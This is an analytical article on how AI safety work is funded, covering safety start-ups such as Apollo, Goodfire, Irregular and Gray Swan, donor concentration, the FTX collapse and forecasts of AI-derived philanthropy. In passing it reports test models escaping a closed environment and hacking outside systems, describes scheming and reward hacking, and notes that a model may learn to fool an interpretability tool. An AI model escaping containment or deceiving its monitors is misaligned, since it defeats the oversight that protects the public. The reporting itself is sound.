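| Monitoring | Watches an AI agent at work and flags or blocks harmful actions | Businesses that use agents | To prevent leaks and expensive mistakes |
| Interpretability tools | Show which parts of a model produce a behaviour, and help to change it | Organisations that train or adapt models | To reduce errors, or to learn what a scientific model has discovered |
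| Security | Protects models and the systems around them from theft and attack | AI developers and large businesses | To protect valuable property |
| Assurance | Sets standards and insures against AI failures | Businesses that sell or use agents | To reassure customers and limit losses |

Developers could do all their own testing, but outsiders would have less reason to believe the results. Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the start-up Von, told CNBC that developers do not want to assess their own work, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*. He named Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among the few organisations with the skills to do this for them.

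Other businesses buy protection because their existing security software doesn't suit AI. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* explains that older tools scan for inputs already known to be harmful. Attackers can search for new wording that gets around an AI model's training, and they increasingly use another model to do the searching.

### Work that helps the buyer and work that helps everyone

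Suppose a bank expects to lose $5 million a year because its AI agent leaks customers' data. A monitor that prevents half of this loss is worth up to $2.5 million a year to the bank, so a start-up could sell it one.

Now suppose a research team could reduce the chance of a worldwide AI catastrophe by one in a million, and that the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The research is worth:

$100 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = $100 million

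If the bank would bear one ten-thousandth of the loss, its share of the benefit is $10,000, and it gets that benefit whether or not it pays. The team might therefore find no buyer even at $10 million, a tenth of what the work is worth to the world.

Gray Swan tests and protects AI systems. When it launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December, the company explained that it charges AI developers for private evaluations but pays for its public ones itself (Gray Swan, 2026). The tracker compares models on 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with NVIDIA. Gray Swan lets anyone reuse the results for free, so it can hardly earn money from them directly, but the tracker may attract customers.

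Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, makes the most careful argument for selling safety work in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), but he accepts that much of the field should stay noncommercial. Theoretical alignment has no obvious customers, so investors would push a company doing it towards something else. He thinks most governance research belongs in nonprofits for the same reason. Other research could earn a little money but never grow enough to interest investors, and might suit a small consultancy.

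His argument is about tools that solve a customer's problem today and will also help control much more capable systems. A business might buy access controls to stop dishonest employees from stealing data, and the same controls would limit what a misaligned model could reach. Selling to many customers would also give researchers more failures to learn from than they could produce in a laboratory.

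This argument holds only if future systems resemble today's. Hobbhahn says that anyone who thinks safety mainly needs theoretical progress should reject it. He considers monitoring the most promising product, but admits that nobody has yet verified this in practice. He published the essay as Apollo was becoming a company, so he had a stake in the conclusion, though he is unusually frank about how it could be wrong.

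### The record of five start-ups

**Goodfire** has raised the most money of the five. It started in 2024 as a public benefit corporation, with $7 million to build tools for understanding and correcting models. Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* reports that Anthropic invested in Goodfire's next round. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

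Goodfire's partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* says the company halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model. The second result is valuable science but has little to do with preventing AI catastrophe.

Goodfire is also putting more effort into training models, not just examining them. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* reports that safety researchers disagree over whether this weakens interpretability as an independent check. A model rewarded for looking honest to an interpretability tool may learn to fool the tool instead of becoming honest.

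Goodfire still does research that no customer is likely to have ordered. In October its researcher Nick Cammarata published an essay on GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons (its basic computing units). Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he could interpret only 1.7% of them in 2023. After using modern AI tools to help study a random sample of 500, he now thinks that about 70% of those have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that researchers can be sure they have the complete picture, since neurons may do something different in combination. Nobody knows yet whether the method works on frontier models.

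**Apollo Research** studies scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. It used to operate under a nonprofit sponsor, but in January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation to sell its work. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale.

The venture firm 50Y led the new company's first investment round, but Apollo did not announce its size. The company hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property and bought it at that price. This protects the donors who had paid for the work, provided the valuation was fair. Charitable money still supports Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

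Apollo's first product monitors AI agents that write code. A month before the conversion, the AI Safety Fund had announced a grant to Apollo for monitors that detect scheming. The two projects may have little in common, but a donor who funds research at a company that sells a similar product should ask which results will stay public.

**Irregular** tests how well models can hack. It began in 2023 as Pattern Labs, and in September 2025 it announced $80 million from investors led by Sequoia and Redpoint. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, it was then valued at $450 million and had about 35 employees. Irregular says its work has influenced the testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.

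Irregular's tests also caused some of the year's worst incidents. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened during these tests, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have disclosed incidents in them too. Models that should have been in a closed environment reached the internet, and some hacked into outside systems. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the company fixed the fault the same day.

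Asked in August, a spokesperson for Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to work with Irregular. They may think the fault was minor or have few other suppliers to choose from.

**Gray Swan**, founded in 2023 by Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, has the clearest link between research and sales. It runs the Arena, where more than 23,000 people try to make models break their rules. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer who earned $10,000 there over almost a year. Gray Swan uses the attacks to train one product that automatically probes customers' systems and another that blocks harmful requests and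 answers.

In May 2026 Gray Swan raised $40 million. Forbes puts its valuation at $200 million. The company said at the time that it had more than 20 customers and that 11 recent system cards cited its work. It also publishes research, including AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks.

**Conjecture** is the oldest of the five. Connor Leahy and two co-founders started it in London in late 2021 to do alignment research as a business, and it raised $10 million from venture capitalists. Few companies then had an AI agent worth monitoring. Leahy was chief executive until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. His departure is weak evidence against this kind of business, though it doesn't prove that Conjecture failed.

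Goodfire, Irregular, Gray Swan and Conjecture have raised at least $337 million between them, almost as much as Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. This money came from investors, so it reflects what they expect customers to pay in future. Part of it will go to sales and marketing. Gray Swan, for example, said it would use part of its new money to reach more customers.

### Funders who back companies and nonprofits

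A founder who isn't sure whether an idea can make money may not want to choose a legal form right away. Hobbhahn suggests a funder could pay for six months of exploration, then treat the money as an investment if the project becomes a company or a donation if it becomes a nonprofit. Several funders already support both kinds of organisation.

Halcyon Futures invests in companies and makes seed grants of up to $3 million to nonprofits. It also offers up to $500,000 to people changing careers. By its own count, it has supported 200 career moves and helped launch 30 organisations and companies, which have raised $500 million in follow-on funding. That is an average of almost $17 million each, but one or two very large rounds could account for most of the total. The total also doesn't show how much safety research the organisations have done, or whether they would have raised the money without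 Halcyon.

Macroscopic makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million and also invested in Apollo. It can choose the form of support that suits each project, but its staff must then judge both whether research is useful and whether a company can survive.

BlueDot Impact works with much younger projects. According to Manifund, its Seed Grants provide $20,000 to $200,000 over six to twelve months and are open to some for-profit companies. BlueDot takes about four weeks to decide and can introduce founders to larger funders. It has not published a total for the programme. The ten projects it was suggesting to applicants in November were all in biosecurity.

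In October 2026 BlueDot and the start-up investor Entrepreneurs First announced Fulcrum, which begins with a seven-day remote challenge. People who finish it can be considered for BlueDot grants or for fellowships and investments from Entrepreneurs First. This is close to Hobbhahn's suggestion. The partners have not published amounts or deadlines, and it is too early to know whether Fulcrum will produce useful organisations.

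### Drift towards what sells

Hobbhahn calls the main danger "getting pulled sideways". A start-up might begin by selling safety tests to AI developers, who then ask for tests of general ability and environments for training their models. Those products make more money, so the start-up hires more people to build them. Or it may find that developers are too small a market and turn to ordinary businesses whose problems have little to do with advanced AI.

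The founders can justify every step, because extra revenue could pay for more safety research. Hobbhahn worries about his own reasoning here, so he wants founders who care about the mission and a board that can hold them to it. Apollo has reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth once the board grows that large, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo holds the first of these seats. But these directors have only a third of the votes, so they can object to a change but can't block it if the other directors want it.

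A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay is less worried, arguing that most successful start-ups change direction, so founders should first build whatever sells and return to safety when they have more money and staff. This is sensible advice for building a company but much less reassuring about safety, because the investors and employees who join a profitable business may see no reason to return to a less profitable one.

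### Evaluators paid by the companies they test

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income may soften a report to keep the contract. Confidentiality is a related problem. Customers often expect it from a supplier, and Irregular refused to discuss its other clients, but the public needs to know when a fault in one company's tests could affect another's.

METR avoids the problem by refusing the developers' money. Gray Swan says it keeps full editorial control of its public evaluations and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. In its initial tests of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work, models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both customers, did best. This is weak evidence of bias, since Gray Swan also works for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, whose models did worse. It also publishes the underlying results, so outsiders can check them.

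Kolter's position is more awkward. He co-founded Gray Swan, which sells services to OpenAI, and is its chief scientist. He also chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, so he helps oversee the safety of one of his company's customers. His knowledge of how models fail is a good reason to have him on the committee. But he would have to stay out of any decision about Gray Swan's contracts, and he may find it hard to judge test results that his own company produced.

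### Safety tools that speed up development

A monitor that prevents expensive mistakes also makes an AI agent more useful. Gray Swan has told businesses that its platform lets them "innovate at full speed without compromising security". A commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* was thinking of building safety monitors, but worried that in practice they would just make AI more reliable for commercial use.

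Supporters see this as an advantage. If safer systems are also more valuable, companies will want to pay for safety, and nobody has to persuade them to make a sacrifice. A commenter on *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* argues that only a small set of start-ups do harm, mainly those that try to build very powerful AI or speed up AI research itself. Selling training environments to a frontier developer directly helps it build a more capable model, while helping a bank use an existing model safely adds a little to demand for AI.

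*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that AI companies already do as much safety work as their commercial interests justify. If a start-up supplies a safeguard that a developer would have built anyway, the developer can cut its own safety spending, and overall safety hardly changes. By this argument, the products that are easiest to sell may improve safety the least. Hobbhahn replies that customers often don't know what they need until somebody builds it, and that ordinary companies would act too late because they respond to harm that has already happened. His reply is more convincing for new methods than for tests that several companies already offer.

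### Demand created by law

A law requiring outside audits would force AI developers to buy them. California's bill SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The state's 2025 safety law does not require outside audits.

Required audits could also change which tests companies sell. Without a requirement, a developer may ask only for tests of problems that worry its customers, such as leaks. Legislators could require tests of whether a model schemes or helps with biological weapons, and make the auditor publish the results. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. It argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This reasoning is sound, though Apollo would gain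 business from such a rule.

If a law let developers choose their auditors and required only a pass, they might choose the cheapest or most lenient. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors and collecting the fees itself. The audits would also require enough qualified people, and Irregular, one of the leading testers, has only about 35 employees. If the law took effect before there were enough auditors, it could produce a lot of paperwork and little testing.

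The market might still be small. If ten developers each had to buy $5 million of audits a year, the total would be $50 million. That would support several good evaluators but hardly justify a billion-dollar valuation, so investors would still push companies towards other customers. Auditors need methods that already exist, so this spending would also not fund the theoretical work that has no buyer today.

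Safety companies also have a financial interest in laws that require audits. The campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded the safety company Gray Swan. He gave up his shares after critics said he could profit from the bill's audits. Coefficient's decision to give away its shares in AI companies addresses the same conflict, but founders who keep their companies still have it.

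## How far the field depends on a few donors and on AI share prices

Customers now pay for some safety work, but research that nobody wants to buy still depends on donors, and mostly on one couple. The funders that Manifund lists gave about $566 million in 2025, and $409 million of it came through Coefficient Giving:

$409M ÷ $566M ≈ 72%

Manifund expects Coefficient's share to be smaller in 2026, although its giving more than doubles:

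$1,000M ÷ $1,852M ≈ 54%

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each share and adding up the results. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equally large funders that would make the field just as concentrated, which is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026.

These figures have the same faults as the table they come from, and some of the faults can be corrected:

| Assumption | Sum in $ millions | Coefficient's share |
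|---|---|---|
| 2025, as listed | 409 ÷ 566 | 72% |
| 2025, using Coefficient's own figure for AI safety | 351 ÷ 508 | 69% |
| 2026, as listed | 1,000 ÷ 1,852 | 54% |
| 2026, if the $1 billion includes $150 million for biosecurity | 850 ÷ 1,702 | 50% |
| 2026, if the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it announced | 1,000 ÷ 1,732 | 58% |

Double counting hardly matters, since even leaving out BlueDot, which Coefficient helps to fund, would not change the 54%. The apparent growth of the other funders is the weakest part of the comparison, because $550 million of their $852 million comes from a guess about the OpenAI Foundation and from the targets of Longview and Astralis.

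Counting donors instead of funds makes the field look more concentrated. Moskovitz and Tallinn fund all of SFF's main round, and the launch plan for Lightcone Commons called for them to give about $15 million to its first round. Coefficient's staff expected the $1 billion to come from Good Ventures alone, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. If so, Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn and the OpenAI Foundation provide about 72% of the 2026 total.

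Coefficient also advises other donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed over $200 million of other people's money in 2025, across all its causes. New donors make the field less dependent on one fortune, but if they follow Coefficient's advice, the field still depends on the judgement of Coefficient's staff.

### The collapse of FTX

The field has already lost one of its largest donors. The Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, possibly as much as $1 billion. Longterm Wiki puts its grants at $132 million, including about $32 million for AI safety. The fund reported $132 million in grants and investments by the end of June, and more than $160 million by September. These were commitments, so some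 of the $32 million may never have reached researchers. Still, $32 million was more than Open Philanthropy's technical grants that year, by Cotra's estimate.

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

Some grantees then faced the risk that they might have to return money they had already received. Under American bankruptcy law, administrators can often recover payments that an insolvent company made in the previous two years if it got nothing of similar value in return. This includes charitable gifts, even if the charity knew nothing about the fraud and has spent the money.

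FTX's administrators sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million it had received from FTX. They sued Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Lightcone Commons, for almost $5 million. Effective Ventures, then the legal entity for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to return $26.8 million, only part of which had been for AI safety. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it would return its $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

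Open Philanthropy filled part of the gap. It first paused most new commitments on catastrophic risks while it worked out what the collapse meant, then invited applications from FTX's grantees. SFF offered quick Speculation Grants, and smaller funders helped people who needed a few thousand dollars to keep going.

Open Philanthropy also had less money in 2022, because falling share prices had cut its available assets by about 40%. In July it reduced its planned giving to GiveWell's charities for the year from $500 million to $350 million. Having a second donor therefore protected the field less than it seemed to, because the same market downturn hurt both donors.

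The field's growth after the collapse doesn't prove that losing a large donor is harmless, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and the release brought new attention and money. Today's largest funder, Coefficient, would also be much harder to replace. If it stopped giving, the other twelve funders in Manifund's table would have to more than double their 2026 grants to make up the difference.

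A contributor to *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggests that things might have gone better if grantees had saved much of FTX's money. That would be good advice if the donor's wealth had simply fallen, but after a fraud, unspent money is the easiest for administrators to recover.

### The forecasts of $37 billion and $40 billion a year

The field may soon have many more donors, but much of their wealth would come from two companies. Nan Ransohoff works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated how much money AI would add to American philanthropy from three sources:

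| Source | Calculation | Charitable assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | About $220 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a $900 billion company | About $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | Adjusted from an earlier estimate of their charitable accounts | About $60 billion |

The total is $370 billion, and she assumes the donors would like to give away a tenth of it each year:

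$370B × 10% = $37B

She also gives a higher figure of around $100 billion, which assumes that both companies double in value and that donors spend 15% a year.

When Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gave his estimate of "$40-ish billion" in an interview with Smith, he was describing what would happen if donors spent as fast as Ransohoff had assumed, so the estimate isn't independent confirmation. He had been more cautious in a July discussion, published by Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*. There he called OpenAI and Anthropic "potentially volatile companies" and said the range of outcomes was much wider than a single number suggested.

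Ransohoff's method gives a slightly higher estimate with later prices. At OpenAI's November valuation, the Foundation's stake was worth perhaps $275 billion. At Anthropic's offer price, the founders' pledges were worth $112 billion, and the employees' pledges and matching shares were worth $66 billion. A tenth of the total would be about $45 billion a year, excluding Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund.

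The spending rate is at least as uncertain as the share prices. Rob Reich, the other speaker in the Asterisk discussion, said that even in earlier booms the wealthy gave away only 1% to 1.5% a year. His rate seems to apply to all their wealth and Ransohoff's to money already set aside for charity, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. If donors gave away 5% of their charitable assets a year, the usual minimum for a private foundation, her $37 billion figure would fall to $18.5 billion.

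Reich is especially worried about donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout. Berger replied that they pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answered that an average can hide accounts that sit untouched for decades. He also thought the forecast could be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have good reason to give quickly.

Neither forecast shows how much would go to AI safety. If the field received 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion, it would get $1.85 billion a year, the same as Manifund's total for 2026. Advocates for other causes also want the money. For example, the Center for Global Development's series *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) proposes spending on vaccines, maternal health and similar work.

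### From the share price to a grant

A donor's yearly grants for AI safety can be written as:

*G* = *N* × *P* × *r* × *a*

Here *N* is the number of shares set aside for charity and *P* is their price. The donor gives away a fraction *r* of the assets each year, and a fraction *a* of those gifts goes to AI safety. The donor must also be free to sell the shares, and most of Anthropic's employees will not be until spring 2027.

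Suppose a donor has a billion shares at $83, gives away 10% of their value a year and puts 5% of the gifts into AI safety. The donor has already promised $200 million of next year's money to existing grantees. Then the share price falls by 80%, to $16.60. The table shows what happens if the donor kept all the shares, and what happens if the donor sold half at $83 and held the cash.

| | Before the fall | After it, all shares kept | After it, half sold earlier |
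|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $83B | $16.6B | $49.8B |
| All gifts for the year | $8.3B | $1.66B | $4.98B |
| AI safety | $415M | $83M | $249M |
| Left for new AI safety grants | $215M | Nothing, with $117M of promises uncovered | $49M |

New organisations would lose the most, because the donor would probably pay existing grantees first. Even the donor who sold half the shares has 77% less for new grants, although total assets fell by only 40%.

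The donor can change the percentages. The original $415 million would be only 2.5% of the remaining $16.6 billion, so someone who cared most about AI safety could maintain that funding by cutting other causes or spending the fortune faster. A very rich donor's priorities may therefore affect AI safety funding more than the share price does.

Donors who hold AI shares can guard against a fall in price by selling early. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI plans to press the OpenAI Foundation to diversify in case the AI bubble bursts. Selling will be easier after OpenAI lists its shares, but the Foundation would miss any later rise in the price of those it sold.

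### How likely a crash is, and whether it would matter

Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, wrote a list of questions for an AI safety strategy meeting in October 2026 and published it in late November with comments from about five people. Chen asks how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier developers are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter, who is generally optimistic about these companies, thought the chance was "not that low". The commenter reported a 10% estimate from Claude but would have guessed higher. These are informal guesses, but even a 10% chance is high enough for a research group to plan for.

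Another comment was that the exposure might not matter, because the field would need money much less after a crash. If share prices fell because AI had stopped improving, the most dangerous systems would be further away and researchers would have more time. AI companies would also compete less for researchers, so salaries would probably fall and each grant would pay for more work.

AI shares are a kind of insurance for donors to safety research, since they pay best when AI is advancing quickly and the research is most urgent. But if most of the field's donors own the same shares, they will all be rich then, and an extra dollar will help the field less than it would after a crash.

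Another weakness in the argument that a crash wouldn't matter is that AI share prices could fall without progress stopping. Cheap competitors could take the leading companies' customers while models keep improving. Chen's own example is a government that shuts Anthropic down in favour of a competitor's chatbot. The danger would then be as great as before, and companies short of money might cut their own safety teams just as outside grants ran out. Even a real pause in progress could do lasting damage if experienced researchers left for other fields.

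The link between AI valuations and safety funding is still weaker than some accounts suggest. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", and uses Redwood's investigation of OpenAI as the example. But Coefficient had agreed to fund Redwood before OpenAI or Anthropic listed, and the money came mainly from a fortune made at Facebook. Stan's description is much more accurate for the money that Anthropic's staff have promised. A general fall in AI shares could still hurt the Facebook fortune, because Facebook's parent company, Meta, has invested heavily in AI.

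### Donors who own AI shares

Several of the field's main donors were also early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. The other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. Bankman-Fried led the next round in 2022. FTX's administrators later sold its stake for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers.

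The people or organisations behind four of Manifund's thirteen funders helped Anthropic get started, and the OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Some of the investors may have sold their shares since.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it, a spokesperson told The New York Times, according to KSL. The couple did not disclose which nonprofit. If it funds causes they support, a higher Anthropic share price still means more money for their philanthropy. Coefficient's arrangement with the Against Malaria Foundation is clearer because the recipient is publicly known and does no work on AI.

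Tallinn has defended investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on safety. He argues that prominent founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so his investment hardly speeds them up, though he accepts that critics have a fair point. He hasn't published the current size of his AI holdings. His giving also depends on other volatile assets. From 2020 to 2024 he tied his yearly pledge to the price of the cryptocurrency ether.

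Critics of these ties don't need to show that any donor tells grantees what to say. A donor who owns Anthropic shares may honestly come to believe that Anthropic is the responsible company, and hire advisers who agree. Researchers who want grants have a reason to be polite about the company. Even after FTX failed, the same contributor to *The funding conversation we left unfinished* was reluctant to insult Bankman-Fried in case he became powerful again. Anthropic's staff will soon be among the field's largest donors, so researchers have a similar reason to avoid offending them.

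Defenders can point to what these donors fund. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could lower the value of his AI shares. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for frontier developers that inspect one another's security. Berger told Smith that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that companies shouldn't necessarily regulate themselves.

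Tallinn's record is good evidence that owning shares doesn't stop a donor from supporting restrictions on the whole industry. It is weaker evidence that donors don't favour one company over another, because strict rules might hurt every developer, while a report that damages only OpenAI could help Anthropic. Comparing how often groups with these donors criticise each company after similar incidents would be a useful check. The results would be hard to interpret, because the companies behave differently and give outsiders different amounts of access, but a large gap would be worth explaining. Donors could make the comparison more useful by publishing their AI holdings.

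### Whether the field can use the money

80,000 Hours' best guess in *Grantmaking for AI safety* is that philanthropists have given less than $5 billion to AI safety in total. If Ransohoff is right, the article says, the field could receive that much every year. At $500,000 a year each, including computing and overheads, $5 billion a year would pay for 10,000 researchers.

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated in March that only 30 to 60 people in the world worked as AI safety grantmakers. If they had to give away $5 billion a year, each would handle $83 million to $167 million. Manifund now counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grant teams alone, so Hazell probably used a narrower definition or the number has grown. Even 100 grantmakers would each have to give away $50 million a year, about twice Coefficient's current average.

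The supply of good projects has grown. The blogger thezvi, who has evaluated applications for SFF, struggled to find any worth funding in 2021. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) reports that by 2025 there were many good applicants, and some were growing beyond what SFF could support. Much of the new money is also going to larger projects. Tsimerman's institute, for example, hopes to employ 30 to 100 mathematicians by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

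But the same post says that "billionaires have most of the obvious things covered" and suggests that small donors consider giving to political groups and candidates who can't take some kinds of institutional money. Leicht fears that new donors to politics will overload the few existing groups or not give at all.

Grantees could spend more money on computing without hiring as many new staff, particularly if AI systems can do much of the research. But they would then spend part of the money on models from the companies whose risks they are studying.

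Reich also says that new donors want to be effective, to spend their fortunes during their lifetimes and to avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He suggests they give through an organisation such as Coefficient, which already has the staff. This would help the money move faster but leave more decisions to the field's dominant funder. Berger expects well under half of the new donors' money to follow Coefficient's advice, partly because the OpenAI Foundation controls about half of that money and makes its own choices.

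Donors who can't find enough good projects can wait, but waiting is risky if their money stays in AI shares. If they sold some of the shares and held the proceeds in assets unrelated to AI, grantmakers would have time to find and build better projects, and the grants would depend less on what two companies are worth when the projects are ready.
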